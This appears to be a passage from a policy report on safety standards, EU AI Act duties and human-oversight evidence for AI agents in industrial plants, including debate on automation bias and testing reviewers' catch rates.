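For now, the safest approach is to credit only conventional protections, such as a relief valve and a trip with its own sensor, and to treat the agent as another possible cause of danger. The filter is still worth having because it reduces how often those protections have to act, but the plant shouldn't use it to justify a weaker trip system.

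### Standards and tests in development

Standards for AI in safety systems are less developed. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but it predates LLMs and does not explain how to assess one. In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. The two bodies then began work on TS 22440, a specification with requirements.

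Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. The European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists one published standard, on quality management for AI providers. The rest were still in development, so no harmonised standard defined what an adequate log contains or how to test human oversight. ISO and IEC have been drafting a standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970.

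CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports on a conference that the Internet Society of China and the World Data Organization hosted in Beijing on 1–3 December 2026. One forum covered reliability testing of industrial AI agents and how agents from different makers can work together. Such tests could help buyers compare agents, but a plant would still need evidence about its own sensors and equipment before relying on an agent's safeguards at all.

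### Whether the rules ask for enough evidence

Critics can fairly say that these rules require safeguards without requiring proof that they work. The AI Act makes providers test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that the providers set in advance. But neither the Act nor the CISA guidance sets a minimum share of errors that a human overseer must catch. A trained operator with full authority to reject proposals could still approve most of the dangerous ones.

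The rule on automation bias is especially weak. Providers have to help people remain aware of the bias, but in the Berlin experiment 43% of the students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis even though they knew the aid was imperfect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. This matters in a plant because the provider designs the approval screen but the deployer decides how many requests each operator gets. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

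However, there is little evidence to base detailed rules on. Most of the measured catch rates come from students, programmers and simulations, so a legal minimum based on them would be somewhat arbitrary. The right figure also depends on the plant, since missing one error in five may be tolerable for a product's colour but not for a reactor's temperature. A badly chosen rule could even do harm. For example, if a law required a person to approve every setpoint change, some operators would get hundreds of requests a day, and many would probably stop reading them.

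Cost is another objection. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only delayed the duties. If the standards are late again, companies could face those duties in 2027 without an agreed way to show that they comply.

The two sides disagree more about fixed requirements than about measurement. A law could require operators of high-risk agents to measure how many planted errors their filters and reviewers catch, and to report the results to the authorities, without setting a minimum catch rate or prescribing a design. Regulators would then have figures from real plants if they later decided to set a minimum. But such tests take operators' time, and a plant might be reluctant to report that its reviewers had missed half the errors.
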